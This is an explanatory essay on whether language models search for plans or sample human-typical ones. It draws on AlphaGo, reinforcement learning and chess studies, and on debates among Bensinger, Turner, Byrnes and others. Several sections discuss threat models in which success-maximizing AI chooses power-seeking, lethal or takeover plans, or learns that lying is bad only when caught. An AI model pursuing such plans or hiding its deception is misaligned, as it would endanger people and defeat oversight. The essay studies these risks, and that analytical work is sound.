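# Do language models search for plans or sample human-typical ones?

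## What is the difference between searching for a plan and sampling one?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of human writing, and people then use it to answer questions, write programs, prove theorems and draw up plans. Here, a plan is any sequence of steps meant to bring about a result, so proofs and programs count as plans too. Two accounts could explain how a model produces a good plan. One is that it samples, writing the sort of plan that people write in that situation because it learned from their text. The other is that a search takes place, in which several options come up for the case at hand, something evaluates them, and the evaluation determines which one the model writes.

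Suppose someone has five errands on a Saturday: returning library books, collecting a parcel, buying fish, getting a key copied and taking a dog to the groomer. A friend who hears the list will probably suggest an order straight away, most likely with the fish last because it has to stay cold. A route-planning program can instead compute the travel time for all 120 possible orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), discard those that reach a shop after closing time, and return the quickest of the rest. The friend's suggestion is a *human-typical* plan, one that people facing the same task would be fairly likely to propose. The program's answer may also be human-typical, but the program doesn't select for that. If its answer works and almost nobody would have proposed it, it is an *exotic* plan.

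### From text to probabilities

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given the text so far, one run of the network, or *forward pass*, yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax then raises the number e to each score and divides by the total, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This drawing is what *sampling* means. The probability of a whole answer y to a request x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

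P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probabilities come from several stages of training. In *pretraining*, the network predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal connections to improve the predictions. The result is a *base model*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the next stage is usually *supervised fine-tuning*, which continues the training on a narrower, chosen dataset, such as examples of good answers.

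*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, trains the model on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under that name. An attempt gets a fixed reward if a check confirms the answer and no reward otherwise, and training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A *verifier* is anything that scores or checks a candidate plan, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. Many recent models produce *written reasoning*, or a chain of thought, before they answer. That text becomes part of the input to every later forward pass, so it can affect the answer.

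### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, gave the contrast between the friend and the route program a more exact form, with terms from statistics. *Direct optimization* computes an answer for this particular case. Write x for the case, Y for the plans under consideration, and U(y, x) for how well plan y works in case x. The direct optimizer returns

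plan(x) = argmax over y in Y of U(y, x)

where "argmax" means the y with the highest score. For the errands, x is the list and the map, Y holds the 120 orders, and U is higher the shorter the trip. In practice nobody can score every plan for a hard problem, so real programs approximate the argmax. Next Saturday's list needs a new computation.

*Amortized optimization* does its expensive work beforehand. Someone collects cases that already have good solutions, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and fits a function f with adjustable parameters θ to them:

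θ̂ = argmin over θ of Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here L measures how far the function's output is from the known solution, and θ̂ is the setting that minimizes the total of L. Solving a new case then requires only computing f(x; θ̂), without scoring any alternatives. Pretraining fits this pattern closely. The function's output is a probability distribution, and L is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text a person wrote. The answer is a sample from that distribution.

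Amortizing a computation means spreading its work over many uses, which can save a lot of time. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example from training an image model, where a fitted network solved a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds. Solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

Amos also points out that the solved cases are optional. One can instead choose θ so that the function's own outputs score well on the objective, averaged over many cases. RLVR does roughly this. The finished model still maps a request to an answer without comparing options, but nobody had to supply answers for it to copy. *Amortized planning*, which means producing plans from a learned mapping, therefore need not be human-typical, because the mapping may favour plans that no person demonstrated.

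A forum summary of Millidge's post, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, treats direct and amortized optimization as ends of a spectrum, and its readers questioned the definitions. One objection was that a language model at temperature zero, the setting at which software always takes the most likely token, also computes an argmax. It does, but over the probability of the next token, and the most likely continuation of a text about errands need not describe the shortest route. The other objection, which is harder to answer, was that a network can in principle learn a search algorithm from data, in which case evaluating f(x; θ̂) would itself involve comparing options. The definition of amortized optimization allows this, so knowing that a model is a fitted function does not settle whether it searches internally.

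### Systems that do both

AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, shows how searching and sampling can be combined. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal options at each, which makes far too many possible sequences to try. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a "policy network" to imitate experts, using 30 million positions from games on an internet server, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. Like a language model, the network ends in a softmax, which gives a probability to every option, in this case every legal move. They then improved a copy of the network through reinforcement learning on games against earlier versions of itself, and this copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

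Neither network looks ahead, yet the improved copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that runs 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on examples had won 11%. Amortized play can therefore be strong, and rewarding wins seems to have made it much stronger than copying alone had.

The full program adds a tree search. Each simulated line of play starts from the current position and follows moves for which the estimated value plus a bonus is high. The bonus is proportional to the probability that the imitating network gives the move, and it shrinks as simulations revisit that move. At the end of the line, a second network and a quick simulated game estimate who is winning, and the program uses this estimate to update the value of every move in the line. After many simulations, the program plays the move it has visited most. Few simulations try a move that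 people rarely play at first, but if those turn out well, the move's estimated value rises and more simulations follow it.

That is how a program built partly on imitating human play could play move 37 of the second game against Lee, which Google estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Silver and colleagues also found that the imitating network guided the search better than the stronger, self-trained one. They presume this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best move.

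People also combine the two methods. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, much of which goes back to an experiment with two choices in a row. Each option in the first choice usually leads to one situation and occasionally to another, where the second choice may earn money. When a reward follows the less likely situation, habit favours repeating the first choice, while thinking ahead favours the other option, because it leads to that situation more often. Participants behaved like a mixture of the two, although some researchers dispute how cleanly the behaviour separates them. In another model in the review, people look a few steps ahead and then rely on habit to estimate the value of what comes after. People can look only so far ahead because N decisions with K options each make K^N possible sequences.

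Even if a model trained on human text only samples, it benefits from searches that people have already done. Much of what people write down is the result of a search, such as a published proof, a repaired program, or an itinerary that took an evening to work out. The model can imitate such text without carrying out the search itself.

### Where a search can take place

Whether "the model" searches may depend on which of at least four places we look in.

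Search can happen in training. RLVR generates many attempts, checks them and makes the successful ones more likely, so the options are compared before anyone uses the model. AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, is a purer case. As Google DeepMind (2017) explained, it started from random play, and its developers trained the network to predict the moves that the network and a tree search had found together. The network could then immediately suggest moves that it had previously needed the search to find.

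Search might also happen inside the forward pass, where nobody can read it directly. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that some Qwen-3 models have internal features that represent a coming word, such as "accountant", and cause the model to write "an" rather than "a" before it. This is evidence that these models prepare for a later word, but it doesn't show *explicit search*, which requires several candidates, an evaluation of each, and a choice that depends on the evaluation.

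Search is easiest to see, or to imagine, in a model's written reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without written reasoning answered "a sugar cube". One with written reasoning listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and Cakir, 2026) reconstructs trees of moves from the written reasoning of models playing a board game. Whether the options a model writes down actually determine its choice is a separate question.

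The last place search can happen is in a program that calls the model. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes the "tree of thoughts" design, in which an outside program keeps the list of partial solutions and decides which to extend. The program calls the model only to generate possible next steps and sometimes to estimate how promising a partial solution is. The whole system therefore searches by design, even if every call to the model is plain sampling. *Inference-time search* means using extra computation after training to generate, compare and select candidate plans, whether in such a program or in written reasoning.

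### Three meanings of "limited to human plans"

Barolo writes that the patterns language models can reproduce are "fundamentally limited to the patterns they have encountered". Such claims are common, and Millidge also argues that imitation limits what a model can find. But "limited" can mean at least three things here, which the errands help distinguish.

Plain sampling never gives exotic plans zero probability, because softmax never outputs an exact zero. Each of the 120 orders has some chance of appearing, even one in which you buy the fish at nine and leave it in a hot car until four. Plans can have zero probability if the software discards the least likely tokens before sampling, as it often does, but that is an adjustable setting.

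A more plausible reading is that exotic plans have low probability. Barolo supports this reading in the next sentence, writing that patterns rare in the training data remain rare in the output. Suppose the best route begins at the farthest shop and passes the front door again halfway through, and the model proposes it once in 10,000 answers. If p is the probability of a plan, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1 in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 samples and 63% for 10,000. Finding an improbable plan therefore takes many samples and a way to recognise the good one among thousands of ordinary ones. A map and a clock are enough to check a route for errands, but many other plans can't be checked so easily. People can also find plans that have a low probability. Lee Sedol won the fourth game against AlphaGo after playing move 78, which Google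 gave the same 1 in 10,000 chance as AlphaGo's move 37.

The probability of a plan is the combined probability of all the texts that express it. The probability of a single text is a poor measure, because any particular 200-word itinerary is extremely unlikely word for word, even if its advice is ordinary.

The third possibility is that each step is familiar but the combination is new. Our errand-runner could have the parcel redirected to the groomer's address and pick up the dog and the parcel in one stop. Redirecting a parcel, having a shop accept it and taking a dog to the groomer are all common, but few people would combine them. The probabilities of successive steps multiply, so a plan made of ordinary steps can be very unusual as a whole. If a plan has twelve choices, and the model makes each one 30% of the time given the ones before, the plan has a probability of about one in two million.

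The redirected parcel is also missing from the route program's 120 orders, so the program would never find it, however fast it ran. A search can find only plans among the candidates it is set up to consider. The full *plan space*, every plan that could be written down for the task, is much larger than a list of orders, and a sampler trained on human text can in principle draw from any part of it. Exotic plans therefore need not come from search, and a search may return none. "Human-typical" also has to describe the whole plan, because recognising every step of a proof is no evidence that a mathematician would have been likely to write it.

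## Why does the difference matter for AI risk?

Several well-known arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous are about how it would choose plans. A plan for reaching a very hard goal usually works better if whoever carries it out has more money, more computing power and fewer opponents. A system that picks plans purely for how well they work could therefore choose one that harms people, even if nobody gave it a harmful goal. A system that writes the plans people usually write would mostly share people's reluctance to cause such harm, but also their bad habits. How far these arguments apply to language models depends on which of the two systems a model resembles, and on whether that changes as the goals get harder.

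### A plan drawn at random

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a bold version of the argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines drawing plans at random from all those that could be written in some formal language, with odds that depend on each plan's length, until one would achieve an extremely ambitious technological goal if carried out. His example of such a goal is fast whole-brain emulation, meaning software that reproduces the workings of a human brain at high speed. Bensinger predicts that pressing a button to execute the selected plan would very probably kill everyone.

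The argument is that succeeding at a very hard task usually takes knowledge and technology that would also be enough to do many other dangerous things. For almost any goal, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats. Those steps endanger people even if whoever wrote the plan has no malice, because our bodies, food, air and water are resources, and because we might build a rival AI that carries out a different plan.

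Bensinger concludes that the danger lies in the task itself, and calls it a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about "agents". In a reply copied under the LessWrong version of the post, Richard Ngo, another writer on AI risk, objected that agents trying to achieve goals are exactly the thing to worry about. If Bensinger is right, an AI that only recommends plans for people to carry out could be as dangerous as one that acts.

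The risk depends heavily on how plans are weighted by length. Bensinger doesn't specify the weighting, but a common choice in theoretical computer science gives a plan of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so every extra bit halves the weight. The chance that the surviving plan is lethal is then the total weight of the successful lethal plans divided by the total weight of all the successful plans. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an earlier forum dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, explains why this weighting might favour lethal plans. Pursuing a goal by acquiring resources takes few bits to describe, whereas human values take many because they are complicated. If a plan needs 30 more bits to state what it must leave unharmed, its weight falls by a factor of about a billion.

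But a plan that involves taking over the world has to include instructions for doing so, and a plan without that step might be shorter. For this reason, a commenter on Bensinger's post didn't see why lethal plans would dominate if the only condition is that the plan succeeds. Nobody has measured how many bits each kind of plan takes to specify, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

It is also unclear how hard the goal has to be. The dialogue with Wentworth is about curing cancer, and one commenter substituted other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster and solving the Riemann hypothesis (then an open problem in mathematics) to founding a ten-trillion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet it plainly fails for chess. Another commenter suggested that a task is dangerous if it is both difficult and entangled with the rest of the world.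 Chess programs do search, but only through legal moves, much as the route program in the errands example considers only 120 orders. This seems a reasonable way to look for the dividing line, but it doesn't settle whether curing cancer is a dangerous task.

### One list of plans, several ways to choose

A small example shows how much depends on how a plan is chosen. A restaurant owner wants to raise the restaurant's online rating from 3.9 to 4.5 by the end of the year and has five possible plans. All the numbers are invented. A harm score of 1 means slightly misleading some review readers, and "human habit" is how often a person would propose each plan.

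| Plan | Chance of success | Harm | Human habit | Share of successes, equal odds | Share of successes, human odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the staff and shorten the wait | 30% | 0 | 50% | 10% | 39% |
| Ask happy customers for reviews | 40% | 0 | 35% | 13% | 37% |
| Give a free dessert for a five-star review | 55% | 1 | 12% | 18% | 17% |
| Buy 400 fake reviews | 80% | 10 | 2.9% | 27% | 6% |
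| Break into the review site and edit the score | 95% | 100 | 0.1% | 32% | 0.2% |

A success-maximizer breaks into the review site. It would do so even if only one person in a billion would think of it, because its choice doesn't depend on the human-habit column. A sampler that follows human habit proposes one of the two harmless plans 85% of the time and one of the two worst plans 3% of the time. It succeeds less often than the maximizer, about 38% of the time.

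Bensinger's procedure adds a filter to the sampling. If q(y) is the probability of drawing plan y and s(y) is its chance of success, then the plans that succeed have the distribution

P(y | success) = q(y) × s(y) / Σ_z q(z) × s(z)

where the sum runs over all the plans. The last two columns of the table come from this formula. If every plan is equally likely to be drawn, fake reviews and the break-in account for 58% of the successes. If the draws follow human habit, they account for about 6%. The plans and their success rates are the same in both cases, so the entire difference comes from q.

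Now suppose the owner demands a rating of 4.9 by Friday. The two honest plans work one time in a thousand, the free desserts one time in a hundred, the fake reviews half the time and the break-in still 95% of the time. A single plan sampled from human habit is as harmless as before, but it fails more than 98% of the time. If the owner keeps sampling until something works, and failed attempts have no consequences, 88% of the successes come from fake reviews or the break-in. So human-like sampling offers much less protection once someone filters hard for success at a goal that decent plans rarely reach. Most of that 88% comes from fake reviews, though, which people already buy, so the filter has mainly selected a bad human habit rather than the exotic plan.

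### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on where power-seeking tendencies in AI come from, based an objection on this dependence in January 2026. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* responds to Bensinger and Zack M. Davis, who had written in a group discussion that convergence on such plans is a fact about the space of possible plans.

Turner separates two ideas that both sides had been treating as one. The older idea, *instrumental convergence*, is that most goals an AI might have would give it reasons to take similar actions, such as seeking power. *Success-conditioned convergence* is Turner's name for the idea Bensinger describes, that most plans that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Because the first idea is about goals and the second is about plans, you could accept that an AI with the goal of making paperclips and an AI with the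 goal of writing a poem would both have reason to get more computers, and still doubt that most successful plans for writing a poem are lethal.

Neither idea, according to Turner, predicts what an AI will do without an assumption about how it selects plans. Turner calls this "AI psychology", in a broad sense that covers goals, rules of thumb, search algorithms and anything else that affects the next action. People who find danger in the task itself are tacitly assuming, Turner argues, that the AI chooses like this:

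f_pure-success(Plans) = argmax over p in Plans of SuccessProbability(p)

Suppose we add a safety constraint and, for the sake of argument, assume that it correctly identifies the dangerous plans. Turner describes this version in words, and in the same notation it is

f_safe-success(Plans) = argmax over p in SafePlans of SuccessProbability(p)

This function never returns a dangerous plan, but its plans may succeed less often. The difference in success probability is the *alignment tax*. For the restaurant's original goal, the unconstrained function returns a plan with a 95% chance of success. If only harmless plans count as safe, the constrained function returns the plan to ask happy customers for reviews, which has a 40% chance, so the tax is 55 percentage points. If the owner tolerates the free desserts, the tax is 40 points. For the Friday deadline, with only harmless plans allowed, the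 tax is almost 95 points.

The size of the tax depends on the world, but whether an AI accepts it depends on the AI. Turner considers two extremes. Some goals, such as torturing everyone forever, can't be achieved safely, so the danger comes from the task itself. If safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from how the AI chooses. In most cases, both matter. Turner treats the claim that companies will deploy success-maximizers because they make more money as an argument about economic competition, which still depends on how the AI trades safety against success.

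Bensinger's length-weighted draw also assumes something about how plans are selected, so Turner seems right that the conclusion can't follow from the set of plans alone. A commenter on Turner's post accepted this but thought it missed the point, and gave the analogy of two equal gas containers joined by an open sliding door. If you close the door, you won't trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. With just 10,000 particles moving independently, the chance is far below one in a billion billion. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door very quickly could in principle beat those odds, but "almost no arrangements look like that" is still a good first explanation of why you will fail. Similarly, a good first explanation of an AI catastrophe might be that most programs that produce a mind-uploading device also kill humanity. Showing that better distributions over programs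 are possible doesn't refute that explanation.

Turner replied that it is still wrong to blame the space of programs rather than how we generate distributions over them, and that how much each matters depends on the task and its alignment tax. The commenter thought either description could be acceptable, and said the discussion had not settled whether AI resembles the gas. In the post, Turner allows for a weaker conjecture, that optimizing hard for success will by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, largely because there are so many unsafe plans.

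The gas example works because nearly every ordinary way of closing the door leaves the particles thoroughly mixed, so counting arrangements gives the right odds. Pretraining, by contrast, concentrates probability on the tiny fraction of possible texts that resemble what people write. Counting all writable plans therefore seems a poor way to make a first guess about a single sample from a base model. Counting might work better as developers select more strongly for success, which is the subject of Turner's weaker conjecture.

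### Do trained networks plan like people?

Bensinger anticipated the reply that AI systems learn from people. In the 2023 post, he argues that machine learning is on track to produce systems whose plans are, in the ways that matter, closer to randomly sampled plans than to those of a civilization of brilliant humans, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He reasons that human plans come from brains that share much of their machinery, and that training an AI on human behaviour doesn't necessarily reproduce that machinery. A system can predict people without being like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being like a cloud. Bensinger also doubts that GPT-like systems can reach a goal like whole-brain emulation, but expects the same problem if they do.

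Quintin Pope, a critic of MIRI's views on machine learning, responded that human plans are evidence against this. Evolution and learning are search processes at more than one level, and the plans of the people they produced don't look randomly sampled. In an exchange under another copy of the post, Pope added that any plan generator can be described as random sampling from some distribution. The description is therefore uninformative until someone specifies the distribution and shows how it differs from the one that human learning produces.

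A commenter in the same exchange proposed a restatement without the random draw. In this version, human plans come from a distribution with many peculiar features due to our biology and culture. Large neural networks lack these features, so their plans will differ from ours far more than any two people's plans differ from each other. This restatement is clearer and makes the disagreement mostly empirical. Another commenter thought the claim was false for language models, because training a network on human text distils human thought, including its plans and value judgements. Someone objected that an idealized predictor with unlimited computing power could learn from the same text and work nothing like a brain, so we have to look inside the network before concluding that it thinks like us.

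I doubt the inner workings matter very much for plans that people often write down, because a model that closely matches human text will produce human-typical plans whether or not it searches for them. They matter more when someone asks for a plan that nobody has written, because we can then predict less about what the model will do from how well it matches past text.

### Search or imitation

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that founds and runs innovative companies for years or invents new scientific paradigms. Random actions would almost never achieve such things, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

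In what Byrnes calls consequentialism, the AI has something like desires about the future, and a search process finds actions that fulfil them. Byrnes includes both planning algorithms and reinforcement learning, so the search may happen during training. These methods look for actions that maximize an objective by any available means, and Byrnes expects them to be ruthless unless programmers find a way to prevent it. The objective "it's good if the human is happy" can lead to forcibly drugging the human, and "it's bad to lie" can turn into "it's bad to get caught lying".

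The other explanation is that the AI imitates people. An AI trained to predict what a skilled person would do can then do it, and it isn't ruthless by default because most people aren't. Byrnes believes today's language models get nearly all their abilities this way. Whether that's true depends partly on how much reinforcement learning adds.

Byrnes still expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default, because Byrnes thinks it will rely on consequentialism however it is built. If language models keep relying on imitation, Byrnes expects them never to get far beyond what people have written, so developers will eventually reach superintelligence by some other method that uses consequentialism. If someone does get language models that far, Byrnes expects it to be by adding consequentialism to them. Byrnes's main evidence that imitation can't be enough is that people invented language, science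 and industry without anyone to copy.

AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had resisted people for decades, so "far beyond what people have written" has to mean more than proving such conjectures. In the comments on the post, Byrnes asks whether millions of language models, sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, would build up whole new fields of science, each resting on the last. Byrnes thinks this is impossible for language models as we know them. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that errors would pile up unless that decision depended on whether the ideas work. Over the centuries, the influence of the original human text would fade, and this selection would come to shape the models' ideas instead.

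One commenter objected that this describes poor imitation. People invent things, so a good enough imitator of people would too, and it might keep human social instincts. Byrnes answered that a model can learn to imitate Joe before and after he spends a month studying category theory, without learning the process that changed him. A model trained to imitate a thousand students would learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, but not how to develop a field that doesn't exist yet.

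Another commenter questioned whether imitation and a risky kind of consequentialism are the only two options, since people learn a lot from random things that surprise them, which seems to be neither. People also interpret new experience in light of the values they already have, and often notice when achieving a subgoal has compromised those values. Developers could keep training a model's character while it learns, and the commenter put the chance that such a model would stay decent at more than 50%, but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes replied that long-term learning needs some ground truth to keep it on course, and that this ground truth amounts to an objective function, which would gradually displace the niceness from pretraining.

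Byrnes gives humans as an example of a consequentialist that isn't ruthless. Byrnes credits the social instincts that evolution gave us, and says nobody yet knows how to give an AI an equivalent. The claim that ruthlessness is the default is therefore about present techniques, and Byrnes accepts that future programmers might find better ones. In the restaurant example, selecting for success did the most damage when honest plans had almost no chance of working. This suggests that how quickly the human influence fades depends on how often decent plans succeed, as well as on how long the selection goes on.

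## Does learning from human text confine a model to human plans?

Byrnes's forecast depends on the premise that a model which imitates people can't get far beyond what people have written. The premise has a simple mathematical core. Suppose people who face request x write plan y with probability p(y | x), and the model gives that plan probability m(y | x). The average pretraining loss is

−Σ_y p(y | x) × log m(y | x)

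which is smallest when m equals p. A perfectly trained base model would therefore write each plan exactly as often as people do. Asked how to raise the restaurant's rating, it would reproduce the human-habit column of the table.

Millidge applied this to some alignment researchers' hope of asking a future GPT for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training data contain no such textbook, but they do contain speculation about what one might contain, so a good predictor writes more speculation. A better predictor would only match that speculation more closely. Millidge allowed that a model might reach the real solution by generalizing wrongly, but expected such errors to become rarer as models improve.

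The argument is about what a model writes, but a model may be able to work out more than it writes. It could have learned everything the solution requires and still write a guess typical of the 2020s, because the guess is the more likely text. So we have to ask whether predicting text can teach a model abilities that people lack, and whether those abilities would ever show up in its plans.

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, is also sceptical of imitation. In *AI Creativity and Discovery* (2026), he argues that the output of AI that learns only from examples can be "both novel and good, but not at the same time", because its quality comes from the data and its novelty comes from random sampling.

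In Sutton's account, discovery requires trying many things, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. A model that has learned only from examples can produce varied outputs by sampling, but it can't evaluate them while it runs, so it can't keep the best. A person can supply the evaluation by picking the best of several generated pictures. Evolution, planning and reinforcement learning all include evaluation, and Sutton credits AlphaGo, the mathematics program AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code with finding things that are both novel and good. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, it remains open how far such systems can go beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

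Sutton's either-or seems too strict. The random draw chooses among continuations that the model has already weighted by what it learned, so the result can be both unusual and well informed. The redirected parcel in the errands example needs only a few slightly unlikely draws in a row. Sutton also says that variation in practice is partly informed and partly blind, which fairly describes sampling from a language model. The point about evaluation is stronger, because an unusual plan that works is of little use if the model can't identify it.

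### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), a well-known reply to the confinement argument, describes a hypothetical web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. One line might read "8633, 89, 97". Whoever wrote it picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right sees 8633 first, and has to factor it to predict the rest. As the numbers get longer, the model's task becomes harder relative to the writer's.

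Much ordinary text is also, to some degree, harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental outcomes that the researchers may not have foreseen. A writer can spend an hour polishing a verse, but a model predicting it gets a fixed number of computing steps for each token. Even human mistakes can take more skill to predict than to make. An actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes and act them out need not be as error-prone as you are.

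*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* concludes that the training objective keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches the human level. Yudkowsky's post also calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs face a harder task than being a human, and this claim drew most of the criticism. One commenter pointed out that brains predict what the senses will report next, which also has no upper limit. On that view, it makes little sense to call either task harder without saying how well it has to be done. Yudkowsky replied that the post was only rebutting the idea that copying human text can't make an AI smarter than the text.

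Another commenter accepted that a perfect predictor would need extraordinary abilities, but saw no reason to think networks of a realistic size would acquire them. The commenter added that even an extremely capable predictor would still be predicting text. If it wrote something that manipulated people and took over the world, the commenter argued, that would be a prediction error, because none of the people it learned from would have written it. Someone replied that this assumes training produces what it is meant to produce, and the commenter agreed that there's no guarantee it does.

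A base model could therefore understand more than any of its sources and still propose what they would propose, like the actress who stays in character. But Yudkowsky's examples suggest a way past this limit, because some text is written with hindsight. A restaurant owner who writes an article called "How we got from 3.9 to 4.5 in a year" already knows what worked. To predict the article, a model has to estimate which plans succeed, as well as which plans owners like.

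A prompt that looks like the start of such an article should therefore shift the model from the human odds towards the success-filtered odds of the restaurant example, although owners who broke into the review site presumably don't write articles about it. This shift is modest and favours plans that people have tried. The list of primes could take a model further, because a model that had learned to factor could complete a line with factors that no person had worked out. That's possible because the list follows an exact rule, which few accounts of successful plans do.

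Sampled text can also depart from human text by accident. One commenter relayed AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that every token a model samples takes it slightly outside the writing it learned from. A chatbot analysing a chess game might write that someone had captured the queen when nobody had, then build the rest of the analysis on that mistake. No chess book contains such an analysis, but it isn't an exotic plan either, because it doesn't work.

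### Chess without the blunders

A model can also outdo the people it learned from by making fewer mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess, where ratings measure skill. They made three training sets from a database of about a billion games on the website Lichess, limiting the sets to players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on each set to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They never gave the networks the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

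The networks that had learned from players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of around 1,500, but only at a low *temperature*. Temperature is a number τ that the software divides every score by before applying the softmax. This raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of players find the right move and the rest split evenly among six blunders, 10% each. At τ = 1, the network plays the right move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5, the probabilities are squared before rescaling, and it plays the right move 73% of the time. At τ = 0.001, the lowest setting in the study, it does so practically 100% of the time.

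Zhang and colleagues also proved that a low temperature is necessary under simplified conditions. If k players contribute equally to every position, a perfectly trained network learns the average of their move probabilities. Its expected score R is then the average of their scores:

R(network) = (1/k) × Σᵢ R(playerᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(playerᵢ)

Plain sampling from a model trained on many players' moves does only as well as the players' average, so it can't beat the best player. This is an exact version of the confinement argument. The limit doesn't apply when the model always takes the most likely move, because that amounts to a vote among the players, and the right move can win a vote even when each player misses it more than half the time.

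Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the network that learned from the weakest players, the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. At that temperature, the network chose the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time instead of 23%.

A vote helps only if people make different mistakes. The network that learned from players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in that group's moves. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player is like a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. Stronger play may require ideas that a vote can't supply because most of the 1,500-rated players don't have them.

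Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. The network plays the most popular move, so each of its moves is about as human-typical as a move can be. But the players it learned from rarely play a whole game of popular moves. If a player makes the popular move 80% of the time, the chance of doing so 38 times in a row, about the average length of the games the team analysed, is roughly 1 in 5,000.

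Low temperature also suppresses good moves that are rare. Suppose a network gives its top move a probability of 30% and a brilliant one, such as AlphaGo's move 37, a probability of 1 in 10,000. The top move is 3,000 times as likely as the brilliant one at τ = 1, and 9 million times as likely at τ = 0.5. A vote among human players would never have selected move 37, which AlphaGo found through its tree search.

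### Knowledge that no single person has

Besides making different mistakes, people know different things, and one model can learn from all of them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They kept the structure of a real database of people, places and their relations, but replaced the names with fictional ones. They then simulated experts who each wrote paragraphs about the part of the database they knew, trained language models on the paragraphs, and asked the models to complete the facts.

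In one experiment, each expert had a random 20% of the facts right and the rest wrong. A model that learned from 100 of them got more than 80% right at temperature zero, for the same reason that the chess networks improved. In another, the experts were specialists who knew as little as 1% of the facts. The model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough specialists and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

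The averaging proof assumes that everyone contributes equally to every question, which isn't true when people specialize. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's. Both would get 70% on an exam that is half law and half cryptography. A model that learned law only from the lawyer and cryptography only from the cryptographer would get 90%, even with plain sampling. This benefits people who ask a chatbot for a plan that draws on several fields, such as law, finance and home repair.

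The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know that Ana Veld works for Korrin Mills, and another that Korrin Mills has its head office in Tessel, but neither knows where Ana's employer has its head office. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the single facts and on up to 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's field. They then asked it for two-step facts that crossed fields, and it got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names often appear together. Rewording the paragraphs about single facts in many ways raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write down the middle fact before answering raised it to more than 60%, because the model could then recall one fact at a time.

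This is encouraging for combinations of familiar steps, since plans are usually written out step by step. If a plan draws on what a beekeeper, a tax lawyer and a chemist know, each of them might find the part from their own field unsurprising, but hardly anyone could propose the whole plan. Such a plan counts as exotic if it works, even though the three experts might have come up with it together.

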